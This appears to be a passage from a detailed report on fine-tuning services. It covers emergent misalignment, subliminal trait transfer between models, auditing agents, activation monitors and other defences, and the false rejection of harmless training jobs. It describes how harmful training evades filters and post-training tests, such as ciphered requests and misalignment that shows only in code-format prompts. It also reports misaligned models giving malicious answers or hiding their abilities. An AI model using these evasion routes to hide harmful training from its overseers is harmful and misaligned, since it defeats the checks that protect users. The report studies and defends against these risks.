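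To find the cause, the researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen, out of 2.1 million in total, and tested the effect of turning each one up or down. The most influential feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

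Their explanation is that a model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious character is more likely than a careful assistant to write insecure code, so training can fit the customer's data by making the model more like that character, including in its other habits.

A simplified calculation shows how this could explain the educational file. Suppose the model treats the answers as coming from either a careful assistant or a malicious character, with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the assistant. If the malicious character is 50 times as likely to slip in a security hole, each example with a hole multiplies its odds by 50. After two examples, the odds are 2,500 to 999 in its favour. In the educational file the user asks for the hole, so both characters supply it equally often and the odds don't change. Real training changes the weights gradually and needs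 far more examples, but the same answers can still point to different characters depending on the request.

Research on open-weight models supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misaligning data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four such models, and weakened those for being an assistant. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Others attribute the effect to the intent or context that the data imply, or to the training process itself. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still unclear why such narrow training generalises so broadly.

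### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it much less often in open-weight models. They trained 12 of these on insecure code, and separately on secure code so that they could subtract any damage caused by fine-tuning itself. They ran the whole experiment twice, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times. These were the two instruction-tuned models with more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more affected. If this pattern holds for closed models, experiments on small open-weight models will understate the risk for the largest models that customers can train.

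The result also depends heavily on the data. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. This is partly to be expected, because their test covered human safety, which the medical data had taught the models to disregard.

The "overtrained" in their title refers to when the misalignment appears. With insecure code, the models usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

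But the full run was only one pass through 5,400 examples, which is not overtraining by the usual standards of these services. Early stopping also failed with the medical data, because misalignment appeared long before the models had learned the task. A provider could still lower the learning rate and stop training early. A customer of OpenAI can lower the learning rate but cannot stop partway through a pass, because the service saves checkpoints only at the end of each pass.

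Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found another sign that the starting model matters. They could use the activations that test questions produced in a model before the narrow training to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A provider might be able to choose its test questions this way, but it would need the model as well as the customer's file.

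### Subliminal learning

An expert could at least find the flaw in an example of insecure code. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output although the output has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

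1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as a love of cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on what is left, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that in experiments with GPT-4.1, the student model named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Nief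 and colleagues note that the effect was reliable for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which Cloud's group trained through OpenAI's service.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at telling which ones went with the trait. A language model judging single examples would probably do no better.

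A tiny model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers can transfer a preference. Both weights start at 0. The number the model writes depends on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on a alone. Training a teacher model to prefer owls raises a to 0.2, which also raises its number by 0.2. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match that number. Since a and b affect the number equally, training raises both to 0.1. The student now matches the teacher's number and has half the teacher's preference for owls.

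Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. The core of the argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in output on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by J Δ_T. One small training step toward those outputs changes the student's weights by

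Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖²,

which is never negative. So the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst not at all in that direction, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small training step of its own, the student's step also tends to strengthen the trait. The argument needs a shared starting model, because otherwise the student has a different J, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for unrelated reasons.

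The theorem covers one small training step and does not give the size of the effect. A real fine-tuning job takes many steps and imitates sampled text, not the teacher's full outputs. The theorem therefore makes the experimental 60% figure less surprising but does not predict it.

Two later papers dispute parts of the account. Nief and colleagues found that the effect in open-weight models is strongest at a middle LoRA adapter rank and disappears with full fine-tuning. It also depends on the wording of the prompt. One Qwen model named the wolf 50.4% of the time when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only 12.9% when testing used no system prompt. Before training, it named the wolf 8.9% of the time. They conclude that the effect is fragile and an artefact of LoRA.

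Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find subliminal learning with full fine-tuning in small pretrained Pythia models, so "artefact" is too strong. They also found that sharing a starting model makes a very large difference, though it may not be essential. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by 0.8 points.

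### What this means for customers' files

Subliminal learning matters mainly when a customer generates training examples with a model, which is a common way to teach a cheaper model a task. It is not much of a concern when people write the examples, because no teacher model is involved that could pass on a trait. An ordinary hosted model with no unusual traits has little harm to pass on as a teacher. The risk is greater if a company trains a model, fails to notice that it has become misaligned, and then uses it to write examples for a new fine-tuning job from the same starting model. The misalignment could pass to the new model even if every answer in the file is harmless.

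Using a different model to write the examples should reduce this risk, as should rewriting them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But neither precaution is certain to work. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than a list of numbers.

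It is also unclear how much such data can transmit. A preference for owls is simple, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a complicated numerical rule transferred only partly. The student's outputs explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the text in a customer's file.

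Some of the signal may be visible in how often each number appears across the whole file. Tang and colleagues generated random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's but none of its other patterns. Training on these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A provider could measure such frequencies, but it would need a baseline to compare them with, and an unusual frequency would not prove that the data carries a harmful trait.

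Emergent misalignment matters for a wider range of customers because it does not require a teacher model. A company's old support answers may contain bad advice, and its code may contain security holes. The experiments used much worse data than most customers would have, with every answer wrong in the main tests. But Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and somewhat incoherent after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written data. This finding, which they call preliminary, suggests that fine-tuning can misalign a model even when the customer's data contains no errors.

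### What later checks can catch

OpenAI and Microsoft run safety tests on M_D itself after training, and Microsoft also filters M_D's answers during use. These safeguards can supplement a per-example filter by catching harm that no single example shows.

The test can detect only the behaviour that its questions bring out. An emergently misaligned model may refuse every dangerous request but give a malicious answer to a user who mentions being bored. OpenAI's 13 categories include violence and illicit acts, so the test might catch the worst of these answers if it includes open-ended questions. OpenAI has not published its prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code through OpenAI's service and then questioned the resulting models. OpenAI's checks evidently did not stop those jobs, unless the company made an exception for the researchers.

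The same paper shows how a model can pass a reasonable test and still be misaligned. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code format. A provider with one fixed test for all customers might never try prompts like that, even though a company that trains a model to help programmers would use them every day.

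This also weakens OpenAI's finding that the damage is easy to repair. Wang and colleagues had brought the misalignment rate down to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations and also found a rate of about 0.1% on the standard questions, but 0.41% when the questions were in the code format. The extra training had removed most of the problem, but the rest is hard to detect. A test with 100 prompts in exactly the right format would produce no misaligned answer about two times in three (0.9959^100 ≈ 0.66).

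A use-time filter checks the model's answers directly, so it could block advice to poison someone, whatever caused the model to give it. It is much less likely to block a subtly wrong dose or a security hole in otherwise good code, because spotting these takes the same expert knowledge that a data filter would need.

The provider can also examine the model's internal activations. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training file was bad, although the misalignment test still gave a rate of 0%. This is promising, but the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and they do not know how well the method would detect an unfamiliar kind. Other researchers have begun to test auditing agents, which are AI systems that investigate both the training file and the finished model.

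## 2025 and 2026: checks that examine the whole dataset and the trained model

A filter that scores training examples one at a time misses harm that comes only from the examples in combination, and a test with fixed questions finds only the behaviour those questions bring out. An auditor with access to the training file and the model can read the file, guess what the model might have learned from it, and ask the model questions that test that guess.

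### An agent that audits the fine-tuning job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built such an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model. They gave it instructions and tools but no extra training. The agent can inspect the customer's training file, the starting model and the fine-tuned model. Its tools let it

- read single lines of the file, or get a summary of the whole file from a cheaper model that reads it in batches of 100 examples;
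- send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers;
- run the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments, either unchanged or adapted to what it found in the file;
- write and run short programs.

The agent chooses which tools to use and when to stop. It then reports its evidence and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions define 3 or 4 as minor inconsistencies without a clear safety concern, and 9 or 10 as severe and systematic failures. The provider picks a threshold and treats every job that scores at or above it as harmful.

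The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful and reproduced published work on deliberate misuse, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. The other five were benign and were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer (a dataset of rated answers), protein science, Kashmiri text, and the educational file of insecure code. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones.

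With access to all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table gives detection rates for several sets of tools at three false-positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
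| The same, plus a benchmark it can adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten agents and a supervisor, with file and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The fixed benchmark, which most resembles a standard post-training test, performed poorly on its own. Detection rose sharply once the agent could adapt the benchmark to the file.

The 56.2% detection rate calls for some caution. The 1% false-positive rate is one error in 100 audits of benign models, and a provider that accepted no errors would detect only 6.2% of the harmful cases with the same tools. Apparently about half of the audits of harmful models scored exactly 9, as did one audit of a benign model, so a limit strict enough to clear the benign model also clears those harmful ones. One error in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and the 100 audits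 covered only five models. The 56.2% is also the best result from nine sets of tools, all compared on the same 13 models. The result for ten agents and a supervisor looks more robust, since it hardly depends on where the provider sets the limit.

The agent flagged each of the eight harmful models at least once, but it failed to flag them in 70 of the 160 audits. Subliminal learning was the hardest to detect, as one would expect, because the training file consists of numbers. When the agent did flag that model, it had often mistaken the wording of the prompts for a different kind of attack.

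It is debatable whether some of the false alarms are errors. The Kashmiri model did occasionally answer harmful requests, though not very usefully, and training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. Egler and colleagues count both models as benign because the training data had no harmful purpose. An agent that flags them may still be right about how the model behaves, even though the customer meant no harm. Flagging the protein model was more clearly a mistake, because the agent gave it high scores after mistaking its answers for false medical information.

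The researchers also ran their harmful datasets through OpenAI's public moderation endpoint, which flagged nothing in most of them. It flagged the most examples in two files that contained material from HelpSteer. HelpSteer is harmless, yet the endpoint flagged 10.75% of its examples, including a rambling passage about death. A provider that only counted flags would reject HelpSteer before most of the harmful files. But OpenAI trained a model on HelpSteer, so unless the researchers had removed the flagged lines, its limit on flagged examples must be fairly high or its filter must classify examples differently from the public endpoint.

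An audit that used the training file and questions to both models took several minutes and cost about $1, but it detected 20.3%. Audits with more tools cost more, and one with ten agents and a supervisor presumably cost at least $10. A $1 audit is cheap compared with the study's average training job, which cost $120, but it would be a noticeable surcharge on a job that costs a few dollars.

### Why most flagged jobs would be harmless

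Harmful fine-tuning jobs are probably rare, and this affects what a flag means. Suppose that 1 job in 1,000 is harmful, and that an audit detects 60% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are harmful, and the audit flags 60 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs. The share of flagged jobs that are harmful is

60 / (60 + 999) ≈ 6%.

The provider would flag about 17 harmless jobs for every harmful one and still miss 40 harmful ones. Even if the audit caught all 100 harmful jobs, the share of flagged jobs that are harmful would rise only to 9%. For half of the flagged jobs to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%. To show with reasonable confidence that an auditor's rate is that low, a provider would need to audit about 5,000 different harmless jobs without a false positive.

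Auditing the flagged jobs a second time is likely to repeat the first audit's errors, because an agent that mistakes protein data for bad medical advice once will probably do so again. A second audit would help if the two verdicts were independent. It would then flag 36 of the 60 harmful jobs again but only about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, and 78% of the jobs flagged twice would be harmful. A provider would do better to respond to a flag with human review or closer monitoring than with automatic rejection.

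The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. It may be about right for deliberate misuse, but ordinary data can also weaken refusals by accident, and jobs that do this are probably much more common. If 1 job in 10 counted as harmful, about 87% of the same audit's flags would be correct. However, 60% detection would be optimistic for accidental cases, because Egler and colleagues describe subtle, unintended damage as a remaining challenge for their agent.

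### Monitors that read the model's activations

An audit happens once, before the customer uses the model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tests a filter that runs during use, to catch harmful requests that the audit did not prevent. Filters that read the text of a prompt fail if a customer has trained the model to understand enciphered requests. The model must still work out what such a request means, and its activations may reveal that meaning.

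The monitor is a linear probe that takes the activations at one layer of the model, at the last token of the input, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the request is harmful. This requires almost no computation beyond running the model. The researchers trained a single probe on activations from several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, so that it would also work on versions not used in its training.

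The CIFR benchmark contains seven models that answer coded harmful requests, along with a larger set of harmless fine-tuned models. The table gives the range of accuracy on the coded harmful requests. The probe was trained on four of the codes but not the other three.

| Monitor | Four codes in the probe's training | Three unseen codes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0% | 0–0.2% |
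| A separate Claude model, told to look for codes | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
| The fine-tuned model, judging its own input | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| Activation monitor | 100% | 96.8–99.5% |

The fine-tuned model judged itself fairly well, but a provider cannot rely on its judgments because the customer's data could also train it to judge wrongly.

The probe worked well on unseen codes, but it did poorly on coded requests when trained on plain text alone. A single family of codes in the training data brought most of the improvement. The one code the researchers describe as belonging to a new family works on much the same principle as some of the others. They did not test the probe against people who know about it and try to avoid it.

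On ordinary datasets, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time. The base-rate problem is worse here because the monitor checks every prompt. If all the errors were false alarms, a customer who sends 10,000 prompts a day could have up to 40 blocked.

### Comparing the model before and after training

A provider can also look for signs of harmful training without knowing which prompts would reveal it. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the starting model and the fine-tuned one, uses a sparse autoencoder to remove differences in writing style, and measures how far the models' activations still differ. The paper reports perfect separation of harmful from harmless models, even when only 1% of the training file was harmful medical advice. However, its main experiments used a model with only half a billion weights.

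CANARY did much worse in a retest. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models with 7 or 8 billion weights and reported AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The retest used different data, and the paper proposes a competing method, but the result still makes CANARY's earlier perfect score hard to rely on.

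The competing method, TRACE, needs no prompts at all. It starts from the change in weights, ΔW, which for a LoRA adapter is the product BA (up to a constant factor), so the provider already has it. The researchers first train reference models, some only on harmful answers and others only on refusals or ordinary tasks. The average changes of the two groups are μ_C for harmful and μ_N for harmless. TRACE then finds the non-negative numbers a and b that make

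ΔW ≈ a · μ_C + b · μ_N

as accurate as possible, and the score is a / (a + b). If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.75. This measures resemblance to the harmful references and does not estimate the share of harmful examples in the file.

TRACE reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 in four settings, including on data unlike that of its references. Its AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing, on models that misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, but rose to 0.72 after Bao and colleagues added references of that kind.

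TRACE is less useful for a hosted service than these scores suggest. The harmful files in its main tests contained open answers to harmful questions, which data filters catch best. TRACE also uses models trained on ordinary tasks as its harmless references, so it would probably give a low score to a model whose refusals had weakened through ordinary training. It is more useful for open-weight models, where an auditor has the weights but not the training file.

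*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe what they have learned. The researchers gave several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 known habits, such as downplaying fire risks, and then trained a single adapter that makes each copy report its habit. A provider could attach the same adapter to any customer's model fine-tuned from Llama 3.3. In tests on nine models with covert harmful training, another model condensed the reports into five guesses, and one of the guesses was right 57.8% of the time. The method identified seven of the nine at least once in five attempts.

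These rates can't be compared with the auditing agent's. The procedure produces five guesses even when there is nothing to find, so a provider would also need to know how often it flags a harmless model. One result suggests that false reports could be a problem. The adapter produced reports of a model hiding its abilities in 33.0% of responses from two models that were doing so, but also in 15.8% of responses from models with other faults.

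### Constraining the training itself

Detection leaves the provider to decide what to do with a flagged model. A provider could instead change the training so that the harm is less likely to arise. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several ways to do this, including a penalty for moving away from the original model:

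L = L_CE(θ) + λ · D_KL(θ, θ₀).

L_CE is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the model being trained, θ, and those of the original aligned model, θ₀, on the customer's examples. The provider sets λ, the weight on the divergence. The researchers used 0.1.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The penalty reduced the rate of misaligned answers to general questions by at least 90% for each dataset. For the dataset of bad medical advice, for instance, the rate fell from 19.75% to 1.58%.

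How much the penalty limits learning depends on what the customer wants to teach. In one test, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the signs had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy to between 30% and 38%, depending on the difficulty, but fine-tuning with the penalty brought it to only 0% or 1%. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 87.7% with the penalty and to 90.7% without it. Most of these figures come from single runs.

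The penalty depends on how unlikely a change is under the original model, whether or not the change is harmful, so unusual tasks suffer most. Suppose the customer's file trains the model to produce a certain token, and the model has only one alternative to it. If the original model gave the token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the combined loss with λ = 0.1 is lowest when the new model gives it about 97%. If the original probability was 1 in a million, the loss is lowest at about 69%, and a model that writes ten such tokens in a row gets them all right only about 2% of the time.

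It also applies only to the customer's examples. If these contain no harmful requests, nothing in the formula directly preserves the model's refusals, and any protection has to carry over from the prompts in the file. The tests measured misaligned answers to open-ended questions, so they don't show how well the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in ordinary good answers to which misaligned models assign especially low probability. Another method pushes the model's activations toward an "evil" direction during training, so that training does not need to move the weights that way. This reduced misalignment by 96.6% on average, but it kept reinforcement learning from improving accuracy, which stayed at 66.0% when the push was weak and fell to 38.3% when it was stronger. A service that offers several training methods may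 therefore need a different safeguard for each.

### Use by providers

Egler and colleagues cite OpenAI and Microsoft only for the checks those companies document, which are filtering the data and testing the finished model. They write that auditing agents need more work before a provider could deploy them, since an attacker would still often succeed against a detector that catches about half of cases. All eight of their harmful models were trained through OpenAI's service, so its checks did not stop those jobs. The checks' miss rate can't be estimated from these models, because the researchers included only attacks that had worked.

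Some of these researchers work at companies that sell access to models. Schulman works at Thinking Machines, which runs the Tinker training service, and Carlini and three of the people who wrote *Introspection Adapters* work at Anthropic. This suggests that the companies are interested in these checks, but it doesn't show that they use them. Anthropic's undisclosed technique for Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's data filter may already include similar checks, but neither company has published enough to tell.

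A provider that adopted one of these methods would still need others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence at one stage rarely works against an attack at another.

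## 2025 and 2026: harmless training jobs that are rejected

Each check that a provider adds can also reject harmless training files or fine-tuned models. Customers have complained about this on OpenAI's developer forum since 2024, and were still doing so in July 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have published a false-rejection rate. The closest figure is the 1% false-positive rate in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, but that is for a research auditor, not a provider's own checks.

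The forum threads report individual cases. Customers rarely show their files, so nobody else can confirm that the data were harmless, and people whose jobs succeed have little reason to post. On OpenAI's list of forum threads, three from 2025 about blocked files each had 125 to 235 views and at most one reply. These counts don't establish how common the problem is, because many customers probably give up or write to support instead.

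### Files that pass the public Moderation API

In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic researcher describes trying to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. OpenAI rejected the training file, although the researcher had earlier run the same task with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support team advised removing problematic examples and checking the rest with the Moderation API. After a second message from support, the researcher tried a public benchmark of political statements from Twitter and got the same error.

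Checking the file with OpenAI's Moderation API first often didn't prevent rejection. One customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that the API flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file. Another reported no flags and a highest score of 0.12 in any category, but that job also failed. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer removed every example flagged in any category, and OpenAI rejected the remaining 6% of the file.

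In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, from August 2025, a customer asks whether OpenAI uses a stricter system for training files or adds up the risk across all the examples. The only reply is from someone with the same problem. The reports suggest that passing the public API is not enough for a file to be accepted. OpenAI also accepted one customer's files that contained examples the API had flagged, which would be odd if OpenAI used the same classifier for training files and rejected every flagged example.

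The report about 17 of 900 examples appears in two threads, so counting posts overstates the number of customers. Customers' own tests may also give different results from OpenAI's. For example, the script in the August thread joins all the messages in a conversation into one text before scoring it, and OpenAI may not do this.

*OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a similar mismatch at Microsoft, which rejected a GPT-4o job for violent content even though OpenAI's moderation API had not flagged the data. Microsoft uses its own harm types and severity levels, so a clean result from OpenAI's classifier doesn't reliably predict what Microsoft will accept.

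### How the size of the file matters

Even a very accurate filter can reject many clean files if the provider combines its verdicts strictly. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, its errors are independent, and one flag is enough to reject a file. The provider then rejects a clean file of n examples with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of rejection would be about 5% with the 50 examples that OpenAI suggests starting with, and about 63% with 1,000. Customers who follow the usual advice to collect more data would therefore make rejection more likely.

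A provider could instead reject a file only if the filter flags more than 1% of it. The table compares the two rules for clean files, including a case where the filter makes more mistakes.

| Examples in the file | Harmless examples wrongly flagged | Rejected if one flag is enough | Rejected if more than 1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | Almost never |
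| 50 | 2% | 64% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 2% | Almost always | 99% |

In the second row, the tolerant rule rejects a harmless file only if it gets at least 11 false flags. The average is one, so this happens to about one file in 100 million. The rule doesn't help the file of 50 examples, because 1% of 50 is half an example and a single flag exceeds the limit. Allowing every file at least one flag would reduce that file's chance of rejection from 5% to about 0.1%.

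The last row is the most relevant to the forum complaints. A filter's error rate depends on the subject of the data, so a rule that allows a small share of flagged examples does little for customers whose ordinary data is often flagged. In the auditing experiments, OpenAI's public moderation endpoint flagged 10.75% of one harmless dataset, far above a 1% limit.

The repeated rejections look more like a problem with particular subjects than like random errors. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* had to cut a file from 120 lines to 15, removing some lines that mentioned politics, before OpenAI accepted it. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of lines at random, and one flagged line were enough to reject a file, it would reject a file of 120 harmless lines only 11% of the time. OpenAI probably tolerates some bad examples, as its rejection message implies, which would make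 such rejections even rarer.

A 1% limit would let up to ten harmful examples into a file of 1,000. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which even a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless file weakened a model's safety.

### The same data with different results

Some customers report that OpenAI accepted a dataset in one job and rejected it in another. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, from July 2025, a customer describes running two jobs at the same time on files that differed only in whether the standing instructions had the role "system" or "developer". One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other.

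The role label may have affected OpenAI's filter, or the filter may include a language model whose output varies from run to run. If the model made independent random errors on each run, the strict rule in the example above would give two identical jobs with 1,000 examples different results nearly half the time. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complains that OpenAI can also block a dataset a month after accepting it, which could happen if OpenAI changed the filter in between.

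The post-training safety test has also been inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reused the data, seed and settings of a model that had passed, but the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI "has rolled out an update" to prevent this from happening again, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying.

The reply very probably came from VeitB, a forum moderator. The same text appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where a customer thanks VeitB for it and asks for release notes. The customer was told there was no further information to share. *Complete and Ongoing History of the OpenAI Developer Community*, a forum post signed as the work of GPT-5.6, lists VeitB as one of six moderators but doesn't mention a job at OpenAI. The reply is therefore evidence that OpenAI changed something, but not an official explanation of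 what went wrong.

VeitB also gave the same reply to two different complaints. In one thread the model had failed the test, and in the other the test had stopped with an error. One fault may have caused both, or the reply may have been a standard one. A later post in the second thread reports that the error was still occurring.

### How much chance affects a safety score

Two jobs can also produce models that differ in safety even when nothing has gone wrong. Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council measured this in June 2025. They trained the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 and the seven-billion-weight Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each dataset. They ran every combination with five random seeds, which are numbers that determine the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

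Each run made five passes through the data, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after each pass, for a total of 100. They got another 50 by training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They then gave each model 440 unsafe instructions from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had another model judge whether it complied. The harmfulness score is the share of instructions the tested model complied with.

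Training on the original datasets made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama scored 0.73 or 0.82 after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed. This is a difference of about 40 instructions between models that a customer would consider identical.

Scores also varied between tests of the same model, and varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One Llama model refused a request for abuse about Asian students and rebuked the user, but complied when given the same request again. Part of this variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral. The number of training passes also affected the scores.

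These results show how two apparently identical jobs could end differently at a provider with a fixed limit. In the imaginary test with 100 prompts and five allowed failures in each category, if one seed produced a model with a true failure rate of 4% in one category and another seed produced a model with a rate of 7% in the same category, the provider would block the first about 21% of the time and the second about 71% of the time. In OpenAI's sample job the customer doesn't choose a seed, but the finished job lists one, so a customer who resubmits a file may well get a different seed.

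This doesn't fully explain the case of the customer whose second model failed, because that customer kept the same seed. The model's answers during the test or the judge's verdicts could still have varied, or OpenAI could have changed the test. Chance also matters most for models close to the limit, whereas the Canadian models scored so high that a strict provider would presumably have blocked all of them.

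Fraser and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, with the opposite result. After training on Alpaca or Dolly, the model was on average less harmful than the original, though scores varied a lot between seeds. They think OpenAI applied additional safeguards during training or use, which would make the GPT-4o mini results hard to compare with those for open-weight models. According to the job log they published, the model passed a 13-minute safety test. Yet when the Dolly-trained model complied with requests for hateful text, it sometimes wrote threats and insults that the original had not. OpenAI's checks can therefore accept a model that behaves worse in some ways, even though they can also reject jobs that seem harmless.

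### When harmless data look harmful

One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* wrote that OpenAI's filter made it effectively impossible to train on content moderation data, though they had no such trouble with GPT-3.5. Removing the flagged lines defeats the purpose, because the classifier has to learn those cases, as with Ayala's violent examples at Microsoft.

The same conflict is likely in medicine and security. A poison helpline's records contain questions about overdoses, and a file for training a model to find security holes must contain faulty code and explanations of how to exploit it.

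Rejections of political data are harder to classify as false. Several of the blocked files contained political statements or campaign emails, and OpenAI restricts political campaigning. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's questions asked for political persuasion. They dropped those questions. Their purpose was legitimate, but the text they generated may have been of a kind that OpenAI prohibits, and a filter that considers only the text cannot detect the purpose behind it.

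Customers may also be wrong to assume that a harmless file produces a harmless model. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, from July 2026, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a $500 job for "harassment". The training file was about a small programming language and, according to the customer, didn't contain a single negative word. OpenAI's file rejections don't normally name a category, but its post-training test does, so the finished model had probably failed that test. Training on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, so the test result may have been correct, but it may equally have been an error. OpenAI's support chatbot told the customer that the failed job had cost nothing.

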